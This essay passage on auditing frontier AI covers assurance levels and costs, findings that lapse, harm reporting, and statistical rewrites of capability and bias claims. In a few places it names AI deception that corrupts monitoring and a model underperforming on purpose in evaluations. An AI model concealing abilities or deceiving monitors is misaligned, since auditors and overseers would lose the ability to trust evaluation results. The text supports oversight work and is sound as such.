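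In *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), researchers from the institute AVERI and many other organisations propose four levels of assurance. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes AVERI as a kind of think tank that wants to make such audits possible and plans to conduct only a few pilot audits itself.

| Assurance | Time and access | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
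|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks or a few months with one system, mostly through its programming interface | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| Moderate | Months, with some access to the model's internals, company records and staff | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| High | Years, with full access to models and continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
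| Very high | Continuous, with checks on computer hardware and surprise inspections | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend limited assurance for advanced AI in general and, soon, moderate assurance for the leading companies. In January they thought the top two levels of assurance still needed research. METR's examination of Mythos 5.2 looks closest to limited assurance. If so, its result is useful but easy to overrate.

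Cost is a weak objection to the higher levels. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the size at which the FRONTIER Act would require an outside evaluator, even an audit costing $5 million a year would take only 0.1% of revenue. A shortage of qualified auditors and companies' reluctance to give them access are more serious obstacles. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against it, much as European courts can when an employer keeps its methods secret.

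At the higher levels, auditors would examine the whole company, because a model can do harm before its release, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Auditors who could interview staff and read internal records might have learned of OpenAI's early warning signs.

### When a finding lapses

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when any of them changes. The sample safety case from Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of expected improvement in tools and prompts, and for further training that uses up to 10% of the original computing power. If either allowance runs out, the developer has to write a new safety case.

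A negative finding needs an expiry date and a list of events that end it early. The developer will know about some of these events, such as a newer version. But outsiders can invent better tools without telling the developer, so the finding should lapse after a fixed time even if the developer has changed nothing.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends dating every piece of evidence, linking it to a version of the system and comparing each new version with the last. An occasional full retest would guard against carrying over an old mistake, which was the risk in OpenAI's August update on Sol.

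Some problems will appear only after release, and outsiders have found many of the best known. According to Raji and colleagues, the US standards agency NIST did not measure differences between demographic groups in its regular tests of face recognition until *Gender Shades*. It therefore missed that some products were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Anyone who saw only the overall results could easily have thought NIST had found the products unbiased, when it had not checked.

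Raji and colleagues suggest a national system for reporting harm from algorithms. Similar systems have worked elsewhere. Reports to the US vaccine database have helped predict safety problems, and complaints about nursing homes have predicted how well the homes did at their next inspection. But such a system would probably miss some harm, because people in low-income and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to complain, at least about problems such as the state of their streets.

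Outside researchers also need protection. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising, and Instagram threatened a German group with legal action. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice.

### Rewriting "the threshold was not reached"

Suppose that a developer writes, "Model X did not reach our critical threshold for hacking." An invented example shows how much more it could tell its readers:

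> In November 2026, the company tested whether Model X can take over a business's computer network without human help. Specialists spent three weeks preparing a version that would not refuse harmful requests, trained it on successful attacks and gave it the best tools they knew of. It made 60 attempts on each of ten simulated networks, which were simpler than real ones and had nobody defending them. All 600 attempts failed. If the results of attempts on the same network have a correlation of 0.05, the success rate on networks like these is below 2%, at 95% confidence. The company assumes that a model able to take over a real network could also take over one of these, that attackers do not have much better tools and that the model did not underperform on purpose. The finding does not cover a skilled person using the model, or many copies working together. It lapses on May 31, 2027, or earlier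 if the company retrains the model, gives it new tools or learns of a successful attack.

The upper bound depends heavily on how similar the attempts are. If they are independent, 600 failures give a bound of 0.5%. If every attempt on a given network must end the same way, the 600 attempts count as only ten, one per network, and the bound is 26%. The company can't estimate the correlation from 600 identical failures, so it has to use other evidence, such as results from models that sometimes succeed. It would do better to spread its attempts over more networks.

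| Test, all attempts failed | Upper bound if attempts are independent | With a correlation of 0.05 | If attempts on a network always end alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 attempts on each of 10 networks | 0.5% | 2.0% | 26% |
| 6 attempts on each of 100 networks | 0.5% | 0.6% | 3.0% |

A reader can now ask whether 2% is low enough, which the original sentence did not make possible. If the true rate were 2%, an attacker who made 50 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

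For biology, the upper bound may be too high to reassure anyone. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) predicts that most such studies will be too small to have much statistical power, and recommends combining the numbers with observations of how participants worked. That is reasonable, but the developer should still publish the bound so that readers can see how much of the conclusion depends on judgement.

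Even the longer statement does not put an upper bound on the harm Model X could do, because no established method can do that with high confidence. Anyone who requires that assurance before a release should oppose releasing Model X, however good the 600 attempts were. The statement lists the assumptions that someone willing to accept less would be relying on.

### Rewriting "no bias was found"

Raji and colleagues advise auditors to replace the question "Is there bias?" with a precise one, such as whether an advertising platform breaks a particular part of housing law. The answer can then be precise too. In place of "no bias was found", an auditor of hiring software might write:

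> From January to June 2026, the software selected 360 of 1,200 men and 174 of 600 women who applied for customer service jobs at Company Y. The women's selection rate was 0.97 times the men's, with a 95% interval from 0.83 to 1.13. A public body chose and paid the auditor, who had every application and decision. The auditor compared only selection rates, and only by sex and age, and did not test whether the software picks people who do the job well. Only 40 applicants were aged 60 or over, too few to clear the software for that group (ratio 0.93, interval from 0.56 to 1.54). The auditor assumed that another 90 applicants, who did not state their sex, resemble the rest. The finding lapses on June 30, 2027, or earlier if the vendor changes the software or Company Y changes how it uses the scores.

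The auditor has ruled out a ratio below 0.80 for women, but women's long-run selection rate could still be 17% lower than men's. The auditor should not write "no bias", because that would settle whether the gap is acceptable, which is a question for the law and the public.

The finding also applies to only one employer and one job. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) sensibly makes the company that builds a system responsible for evidence of what it can do and where it fails, while the organisation that uses the system has to show that it suits the local setting and the decisions it will inform. So an employer that hires warehouse workers could not simply reuse Company Y's audit.

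Company Y could keep checking the ratio after the audit, but monthly checks would often produce false alarms. At the same rate of applications, about 200 men and 100 women apply each month. Even if the software selected 30% of both, the monthly ratio would fall below 0.80 about one month in eight, and the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be over 75%. With six months of data, the chance of a false alarm falls well below 1%, but a real disparity could go unnoticed for half a year. The company could investigate when the monthly ratio is low and suspend the software if the six-month ratio falls below 0.80.
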